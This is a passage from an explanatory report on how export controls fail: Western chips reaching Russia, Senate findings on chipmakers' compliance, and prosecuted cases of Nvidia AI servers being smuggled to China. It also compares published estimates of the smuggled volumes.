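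That estimate covers all kinds of goods and ends in the month Biden signed the order. It supports the idea that uncertainty makes lawful companies cautious, but it can't show how a bank in China or a trader in Hong Kong reacts to an American threat.

### Pressure on transit states

A government can stop direct shipments from its own territory if it wants to, as Singapore did in 2022. American officials have tried to persuade other governments to act by warning them about secondary sanctions. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that warnings to Central Asian states led to changes in behaviour like those in India. Kazakhstan has stopped reporting its trade, so it is unclear how long the changes lasted, but shipments of some priority goods from the region reportedly rose again in 2025.

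Pressure works best on a country that wants something only the United States can provide. Feldstein and Brauer describe how American officials pushed G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, concluded, "We cannot work with both sides." The UAE was also a major channel for electronics to Russia at the time, but the United States had not used its influence there to the same effect on that trade.

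Closing one hub also encourages Russian buyers to find others. Soon after the invasion, Russian trade officials approached the director of Tanger Med, a Moroccan port. By November 2022, ships were unloading electronics there for transfer to vessels bound for Russia. According to leaked emails, this trade could be worth about $10 million a year. The sum is small, but the case shows that a new transit point needs little preparation.

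Miller thinks the biggest failure was over China, which supplied Russia openly through normal trade routes. In Miller's view, the Biden administration and its European allies were unwilling to spend the political capital needed to change this, although Chinese companies often comply with Western rules when they face American punishment. India's experience makes that argument more plausible, but the downsides of trying the same approach with China would be much greater.

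### Clauses against resale

Since March 2024 the EU has required its exporters to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts for priority goods and some other sensitive products. The rule covers sales to most countries outside the coalition. The contract must also give the exporter a remedy, such as the right to cancel, if the buyer violates the ban.

A clause like this gives an honest distributor a reason to check its own customers and makes it harder to claim ignorance later. It does little against a buyer who is willing to lie, and it doesn't bind the next buyer unless the first one passes it on. Its effect on trade is very hard to estimate because the clause was introduced after Russian customs records had become incomplete.

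A contract clause is of limited use if nobody checks that buyers obey it. Texas Instruments' contracts already contained export-control terms and gave it the right to audit its distributors. But as of June 2024, it had not audited any distributor's compliance with export controls since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

### What the Senate found at four chipmakers

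Russia's imports of priority goods from January to October 2023 involved more than 800,000 transactions. That is far more than government investigators could examine, so enforcement depends heavily on companies' own checks. In September 2023 the subcommittee began to investigate how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments were carrying out these checks. In a report a year later, its Democratic majority staff called the industry's efforts "abjectly lacking".

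They found that the companies had been slow to use available information. The customs data that BIS sent out in early 2024 resembled the data behind a June 2023 KSE Institute report. After that report, several banks contacted the institute to ask whether the data could help them find suspicious payments, but no chipmaker contacted it.

Texas Instruments had the weakest initial screening. It checked customers against government blacklists and its own lists, and used risk software only if it found a possible match. People could buy chips on its website without naming an end user if they ticked a box confirming that the purchase was not for military use. Two days before the report came out, the company said it also screened customers against a database of firms linked to Russian trade.

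The companies also differed in how they answered Conflict Armament Research and others who asked them to trace chips found in weapons:

- Texas Instruments received more than 100 requests from August 2022 onwards. By July 2024 it had not given investigators a substantive answer to any of them.
- Analog Devices had not engaged with any of its 20 requests by March 2024. It said later that it had made contact that July, after learning that the organisation was a trusted partner of the US government.
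- Intel answered 31 requests, but more than two-thirds of the answers took at least six months. Asked about distributors in one case, it referred investigators to the public list on its website.
- AMD replied within three to four months and, where it could, named the distributor and the intended end user.

None of the four companies audited its whole export-control programme or all its distributors every year. In July 2023 an informant told Texas Instruments which of its part families were allegedly being diverted and which companies they were meant for, and sent photographs of boxes said to be going to Russia. The company investigated and blocked the customer, which had bought through Texas Instruments' largest distributor, but it did not audit the distributor.

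The audits that companies did carry out were useful. Analog Devices found brokers selling to distributors, and its chips being resold on the open market and on other companies' websites. It banned these sales and set up a team to look for suspicious orders. An AMD official told the subcommittee that distributor audits were "not difficult".

The investigation is good evidence that the companies could have done more, since some did more after BIS or the Senate asked. It did not measure how many chips better checks would have kept out of Russia. A second report, in December 2024, called the Commerce Department's enforcement "inadequate" and found that BIS lacked resources and relied too much on chipmakers, according to ABC News' *US effort to curb China's and Russia's access to advanced computer chips*.

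### Can a company control billions of cheap parts?

Chipmakers answer that they can't follow every part they sell. RUSI notes that the largest distributors offer hundreds of thousands of products, add tens of thousands more each year, and serve a huge and changing set of customers. A maker of fifty-cent microcontrollers can't know every buyer personally, as a maker of specialised nuclear equipment may. The four companies told the Senate that their customers' customers were mainly responsible for diversion. Russia's purchases are also tiny compared with legitimate trade. China alone imported $349 billion of semiconductors in 2023, well over 100 times what Russia did.

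Bilousova and colleagues accept that goods become harder to follow after each sale, so they conclude that control has to begin with the first sale to a distributor, when the maker still knows the buyer and can set conditions. They argue that companies will invest in such checks only if governments investigate violations and impose meaningful fines. The Senate staff add that banks have to look for laundered money, though money is even more interchangeable than chips.

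Chips are harder to trace than bank payments. A payment passes through regulated banks at both ends, and each keeps a record, but a chip can change hands three or four times among traders who owe the maker no information. Even without tracing every part, makers could ask distributors who bought the chips, compare the names with customs data and refuse to supply distributors that won't answer. AMD's 11 extra discoveries suggest this is practical for the first two sales. It would not catch a trader who buys from an apparently respectable customer further down the chain.

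### The lawsuits in Texas

Ukrainian civilians sued over such failures on 10 December 2025, filing five lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and Mouser Electronics, a Texas distributor. They alleged that the companies sold chips to third parties that they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia (Curriden 2025, *Lawsuits*). The suits sought hundreds of millions of dollars over deaths and injuries from Russian missile and drone attacks.

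The companies got the cases moved to federal court in February 2026 and then asked the judge to dismiss them. At a hearing in May, the two sides argued over whether the plaintiffs had sued too late. According to Curriden, a lawyer for the Ukrainians said they had been "living under an actual bombardment" and that Texas courts suspend filing deadlines in wartime.

On 1 July 2026, in the latest ruling reported, Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case. Curriden (2026), in *Judge*, reports that he found the Ukrainians had not adequately alleged that the companies' conduct caused their injuries, in the sense that the injuries would not have happened without it. Fitzwater also held that federal law did not override the claims, which leaves room for a similar suit with better evidence of causation.

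Such evidence will be hard to find, because a plaintiff would have to connect a particular company's conduct to a particular attack, and many of the chips have no serial numbers. Cheap parts are difficult to trace, which makes it hard both to comply with the rules and to hold anyone liable.

In August 2026 other plaintiffs, a group of Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families, sued the American networking equipment maker Ubiquiti in federal court in Manhattan. They allege that its long-range wireless links were a key part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*.

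### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

American enforcement shifted from Russia towards China. On 5 February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, its unit for Russian sanctions and export cases. From January 2025 to November 2026 BIS imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, worth $5.6 million in total, according to a law firm's count in YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). In the same period it fined Applied Materials $252 million over exports to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that its penalties rose more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. Very little of that money came from Russian cases.

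BIS also stopped adding companies to the Entity List for more than a year, until it listed seven on 25 November 2026 for allegedly diverting advanced computing chips. In August 2025 the Free Russia Foundation (2025), which campaigns for stronger sanctions, had already urged the government to resume regular updates and assess how staff cuts had affected enforcement. Long pauses are especially damaging because blacklisting works only if governments keep pace with new shell companies.

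The EU, by contrast, tightened its rules. Its members had until May 2025 to make serious sanctions violations a crime and to set the maximum fine for the gravest company offences at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. In July 2025 the EU also barred its companies from dealing with two regional Chinese banks. However, enforcement is still left to national authorities, so the EU still lacks a unified enforcement body, a weakness that Bilousova and colleagues identified in 2024.

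American parts were still reaching Russian factories quickly in 2026. YAC News describes a Geran-4 drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on 12 August. Ukrainian intelligence could date 12 of its parts, and seven were made in 2026, including a timing chip with an American company's markings and a March date code. If the markings are genuine, the chip went from its factory into a Russian drone and on to Ukraine in less than six months. One drone can't show whether more American chips are arriving than before enforcement weakened.

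## How do restricted AI chips reach China?

Most AI chips reach China inside servers, which are far bulkier and more expensive than the loose chips Russia buys. In the largest cases, a company in Southeast Asia, or someone claiming to act for one, ordered the servers as if for its own use, but the real customer was in China. Most of these details come from American indictments, and few of the defendants have admitted anything or stood trial.

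### From the chip designer to the data centre

After TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise installs them, usually eight to a server, along with ordinary processors, memory and cooling. The servers cost an average of about $227,000 each in one of the orders described below and about $281,000 each in another.

Server builders sell to large customers directly and to others through distributors and resellers. The last company in the chain runs the servers, either for its own use or as a cloud company that rents out their computing power over the internet.

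Sellers of AI chips usually know their customers better than makers of cheap chips do. An order can be worth over $100 million, and the buyer may have to certify in writing where the servers will go and who will use them. Nvidia sometimes makes its own inquiries about a server builder's customer.

Smugglers often needed only a false customer. Until November 2026, a seller could send advanced chips without a licence to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent company and did not plan to send them on to China. A smuggler's paperwork could therefore look valid when the chips left the United States. A rule that took effect that month requires licences for shipments to those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil, except to buyers headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia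 Equipment to China*.

The chips left the legal trade at different links in the main cases:

| Case | Where the chain broke, or nearly broke | Scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Server builder, whose own executives allegedly arranged the sales | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them sent to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
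| Janford Realtor (Florida) | Supplier and front company | 400 A100 chips exported | Alleged |
| Hao Global (Texas) | American exporter | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| EarthMade (California) | Reseller | More than $300 million of servers | Alleged |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | False buyers in Thailand | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | Alleged |
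| Megaspeed | Cloud company | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Reported by journalists, diversion unproven |

### Super Micro

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. They did not charge the company.

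The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Super Micro, supposedly for that company's own use. In the alleged scheme, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its site in Taiwan, from which they went to the buyer. A logistics company then repackaged the servers and shipped them to China.

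Super Micro's compliance team had to approve the sales. Prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives gave the team false records and later showed inspectors dummy servers in place of the real ones, which were already in China. If the charges are true, one of the company's own senior vice-presidents was helping the customer deceive it.

The only period for which the U.S. Department of Justice gives a specific figure for diversion is late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went to China. News reports often describe the case as a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers, but that figure is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025.

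The true amount diverted was probably well above $510 million. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, quotes the indictment as saying that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of equipment was diverted, and estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, the $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips in roughly three weeks.

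Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he still denied the charges after Sun's plea. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

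Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part or show how many servers reached China. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and Liaw is due in court in May 2027, according to EconoTimes. Super Micro says it is not a defendant and that the case has not affected its operations. It dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. BIS may have already noticed other schemes that haven't yet led to public charges.

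### Front companies and resellers

Prosecutors in a Florida case say a supplier and a front company diverted the chips from legal trade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names four defendants. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied Nvidia chips to Ho and others. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in the United States on a student visa.

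Ho, Li and Chen looked for customers in China and then ordered chips through Janford and another American company, according to the indictment as Fortune (2025) describes it. The group allegedly sent the chips through Malaysia and Thailand, lied about the chips' destination, and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

Two shipments totaling 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and one of 50 H200s, which the government wants to confiscate. The A100 is an older chip, and Epoch AI counts the 400 as only 126 H100-equivalents. That amount is useful to a university laboratory but negligible for a company training a leading model.

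Any supplier should be suspicious of an estate agent that orders hundreds of AI chips. Prosecutors allege that Raymond was part of the scheme, which would explain why the order didn't deter him. They also say that Ho and others bought from other vendors, whose role is less clear. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes still described the prosecutors' account of Janford as an allegation.

A case in Texas is better established because one of the accused, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, as did his company, Hao Global. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop reported that the money came from China through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

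Much of that $160 million worth of chips probably never reached China. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, lists 1,776 chips believed to have arrived there. They would have cost about $50 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each, roughly the price in several other cases on its list.

Two other men charged in the Texas case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Officials announced the case in December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s. The exports were still crimes because sellers needed a licence, as they do now, but the timing probably made it harder for prosecutors to explain why the chips were dangerous.

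The newest large case is in California. On 1 October 2026, officers arrested Greg Lui, owner of the reseller EarthMade Computer. He is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

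According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), EarthMade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with documents that named acceptable end users. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

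The $176 million from two shipping companies should have raised questions about who the real customer was, because shipping companies move servers for other people and have little use for AI servers of their own. EarthMade's bank could have asked who the customer was, even if EarthMade did not want to.

In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

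At least one prison sentence so far has been light. In June 2026 a federal court in California gave a Chinese national a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). A single large order can bring a smuggler millions of dollars.

The court cases also lag behind the trade. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in export cases, said that most such investigations take years (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The prosecutions described here mainly concern sales from 2023 to 2025, so smugglers may already have switched to other countries or kinds of buyers.

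### Two orders that sellers stopped

Sellers' checks sometimes work. Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, allegedly tried to buy 1,250 servers for China and got none, according to criminal complaints summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

The three began working together in about May 2023, prosecutors say. In October, English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million, claiming to represent a business in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China, and English certified in writing that the servers were not going there. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million in advance.

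The order then went to a compliance review. English asked the hardware company to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails about it. The company noticed that Zheng's business was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. It also reminded English that American firms could not sell such equipment to businesses headquartered in China.

In February the chip's designer, also based in California, did its own check and couldn't confirm that the Thai company would really use the chips. The sale fell through.

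Two months later, English tried to buy 500 servers from the same hardware company on behalf of a second Thai business. He signed another certificate, but that sale also failed.

Prosecutors have the group's text messages. In one, English appears to say he faked the company details a seller would want to see. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to recruit partners, which mentioned customers in China and profits of "millions of dollars" per order. Zheng replied within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

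Prosecutors have not proved their accusations against the three men in court. The complaints date from March 2026, and Gerut reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

The order was easier to stop because it was large enough to justify a careful look and two companies examined it separately. The buyers also made a mistake with the emails that a better-organised group would have avoided. The signed certificates did not help stop the sale, but they later served as evidence that English had lied.

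The hardware company refused the first order, but that evidently didn't stop English from trying again with a new Thai name, and it wouldn't have stopped him from going to another seller. More than two years passed between the first order and the arrests. A refusal is much more useful if the seller tells BIS and BIS quickly warns other sellers.

Nvidia says its due diligence has led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. But Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported that American officials had found gaps in it. Both can be true, because Nvidia's checks leave a record of the orders they catch, but there may be no sign that anything was wrong with the ones they miss.

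### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, runs data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, cites Bloomberg and New York Times reports that Megaspeed is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with imports of $4.6 billion up to 2025.

Those imports contained at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion and, assuming most were the more powerful B200s, counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

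Trade records show that Megaspeed imported more chips than Nvidia counted on visits to data centres. This gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some chips might have been in warehouses or awaiting installation when Nvidia counted, and Megaspeed might have sold others lawfully. The two figures also may not cover the same equipment on the same date. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

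Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as its inventory. If it had a parent company in China, its suppliers could have needed licences even for chips that stayed in Malaysia. If it didn't, it could lawfully import the chips and, until November 2026, generally rent their computing power to Chinese customers.

Who controls Megaspeed is disputed. Bloomberg reported that its chief executive was under scrutiny for close ties to China. C4ADS traced the company's owners through corporate records and found a network of people who "may have ties" to the country. This does not establish that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed.

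Nvidia's count is the most concrete information it has given about Megaspeed's chips. In its general response to reports of smuggling, Nvidia told Gerut that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" because large systems are complex and it provides no service or support for diverted ones. These obstacles may discourage some buyers, but the response doesn't explain where the other 50,000 chips are.

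Megaspeed appears to be separate from the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case. Epoch AI notes reports that Megaspeed bought from a different server builder, Aivres, and directly from Nvidia. Together the two cases account for about 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions through 2025. Public evidence of large-scale smuggling therefore depends heavily on one prosecution that has not reached trial and one unexplained discrepancy.

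### University contracts and small shipments

Smaller flows are easier to document because some appear in public records. For a study published in September 2026, C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers.

The Chinese records showed that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts worth millions of dollars each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

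Fifty-six chips fill only seven typical servers, so they are better evidence of who can buy restricted chips than of how many enter China. A public institution that names a banned American chip in its procurement records evidently doesn't expect trouble from its own government.

In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one server in the EarthMade case. That total is less than 3% of the value of the equipment that Super Micro's customer allegedly sent to China in three weeks.

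C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named and covered only about six months of government records. Trade data are also likely to miss the largest schemes. If a smuggler declares a server as something else or gives a false destination, the shipment won't show up in a search for Nvidia chips bound for Hong Kong. The senders of the 50 shipments probably made little effort to hide them.

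India and Vietnam barely feature in the big American cases, which mostly involve Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Of the three transit countries in the C4ADS data, only Malaysia is among the five that now need a licence under the November 2026 rule.

### The resale market inside China

Once the chips are in China, traders sell them fairly openly. American law forbids the export, but Epoch AI explains that selling the chips within China is not illegal. Sellers can therefore advertise online and talk to reporters, and much of what outsiders know about the market comes from journalists who contacted them.

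In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted AI chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later The New York Times counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor told the paper companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

The deals Epoch AI has collected from press reports vary widely in size. A college student brought in six chips, and a merchant in Shenzhen handled 60 A100s. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to visit and check the installation.

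Prices in two of the deals suggest what the traders earn:

| Chips | Cost from the server builder | Resale price | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | 106% |
| 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | 28% |

Epoch AI thinks resale prices may generally be one and a half to two times the server builder's price. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors unauthorised chip sales, told Gerut that "the money is just too good." The mark-up has to cover the people who pose as buyers, the extra freight and the risk of losing a shipment, but even the second deal, which had the lower margin, left $50 million to share out.

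The market grew quickly in the spring of 2025. The Financial Times reported that traders smuggled more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, while the US government was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million. The B200, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, was the chip in greatest demand and was widely available.

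Some of those servers may have been the ones Super Micro's customer bought. The dates overlap, and the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Super Micro products, but it also found Dell and Asus servers on sale and did not say how many came from each builder. Adding the $1 billion to the $510 million in the indictment could therefore count some servers twice.

A large Chinese company could also get smuggled chips without a reseller, by setting up its own shell company abroad and importing servers without advertising for a supplier. Journalists would be much less likely to hear about that. Epoch AI guesses that about four-fifths of smuggled chips go through resellers, partly because all the diversion cases it knows of involved intermediaries. But those schemes are also the most likely to be discovered, since more people know about them and might talk.

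Demand for smuggled chips depends partly on what Chinese companies can buy legally. When the United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, interest in smuggled chips seemed to fall. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered. Nvidia reportedly no longer sells AI chips to China, so a Chinese company that wants an H200 or a B200 still has reason to pay a trader's mark-up.

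## How many AI chips have been smuggled?

By April 2026, prosecutors and journalists had described alleged diversions totaling about 157,000 chips. That month, Epoch AI published the most detailed attempt to estimate how many more had been smuggled. Its central estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (H100e) by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

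The figure combines two estimates, one of chips that left legal trade and one of chips on sale in China. Both use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

### Counting the missing chips

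The 157,000 chips have a combined capacity of about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of that and Megaspeed for 111,000.

The simulation first reduces these numbers because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have arrived. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and assumes the reports are about 80% accurate overall.

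Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling. If the public cases make up a quarter of the trade, the true total is four times as large. Epoch AI uses 25% as its middle estimate of the detection rate, based partly on research into the detection of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often find the earlier sales too.

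A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate and on Megaspeed. It takes the midpoint for Super Micro (about 106,000 H100e), adds 30,000 for the smaller cases, and applies the 80% accuracy discount.

| Detection rate | No missing Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 H100e | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
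| 60% | 180,000 | 255,000 | 330,000 |
| 80% | 135,000 | 190,000 | 245,000 |

The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100e for this side, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's report gives two intervals for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are almost identical, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but it matters at the low end of the estimate, because raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% cuts the total by a quarter. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, although its model gives a 5% chance of a total below 290,000.

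The most important number in the model is a rate borrowed from tax evasion and fraud, which is a weak basis for it. Large schemes involve more people and are probably easier to discover than small ones. If so, the public cases could cover a small share of all schemes but a much larger share of the chips, and the true total would be lower than the model's estimate.

Later reports are mixed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, though it has not said how many it found in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the first column of the table applies.

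Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than were on Epoch AI's entire April list. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and it's unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's own. If most of them had not been publicly reported before, the April list missed a large part of the trade.

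### Counting the sellers

The other calculation multiplies the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The simulation assumes 38 to 150 resellers in 2024, based on press reports. Reporters published fewer counts in 2025, so the simulation uses a wider range for that year, 20 to 200.

Sales per reseller are even less certain. The simulation generally assumes that each reseller sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when H20 sales were blocked, it allows for annual rates of up to 40,000 to include dealers as large as Gate of the Era.

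For example, 75 resellers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in a year. In the simulation, the middle value for the share of smuggled chips that pass through resellers journalists could find is 82%, which would bring the total to about 146,000. The simulated total is higher because a few very large dealers pull up the average. The reseller-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

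Resellers' accounts are poor evidence of how many chips have been smuggled. A reseller has reason to exaggerate stock to attract customers, and two resellers may advertise the same servers. But a reseller with a few regular customers may never advertise.

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversions. The result, 660,000, is still closer to the resale estimate because both estimates include some very high totals that pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the interval, since the two estimates are rarely both very low or both very high in the same run.

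That narrowing assumes the two sides are independent, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers that journalists saw on sale in 2025 may have come from the Super Micro scheme. The uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

Two other public estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and reached a total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI uses the medians below to compare the three estimates.

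| Estimate | 2024, chips | 2024, H100e | 2025, chips | 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The number of chips differs from the number of H100e because some chips are much more powerful than others. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e and a B200 as about 2.5. The chip count was higher than the H100e count in 2024 because smugglers were still moving many A100s, and lower in 2025 because they moved large numbers of B200s.

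The estimates also assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or the similar H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk does, so their estimates differ by 30% in the number of chips but by 54% in H100e.

ChinaTalk reached its total by counting each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e. Using the table's figure of 103,000 H100e instead would lower the total to about 415,000.

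Confusing chips with H100e can also make an estimate hard to interpret. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of "over 450,000" chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That could be Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips, or it could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e mislabeled as chips, which would be only about 350,000 actual chips.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, the resale side of Epoch AI's model follows the CNAS method, and all three rely on many of the same news reports. The estimates can also change a lot when a single case becomes public. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

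As a more direct check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, close to a Chinese start-up founder's guess that year. CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable, so they support little more than the order of magnitude.

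### What share of China's computing capacity?

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.9 million, of which 35% was smuggled. Across the 90% interval for the smuggled amount, that share ranges from 19% to 57%.

The smuggled share of China's AI chips depends on what the total includes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, so dividing 660,000 by such a total would give a share of more than half. ChinaTalk adds about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, which brings China's total to 2.8 million H100e and the smuggled share to 16%. Without the rented capacity, the share is 25%.

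The smuggled share also depends on what the chips are used for. H100e measures only how fast a chip calculates. The H20 scores low on that measure but is good at running trained models. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only 224,000 H100e, so smuggled chips make up less than a third of China's capacity to run models. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips accounted for 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6% of the capacity for running models.

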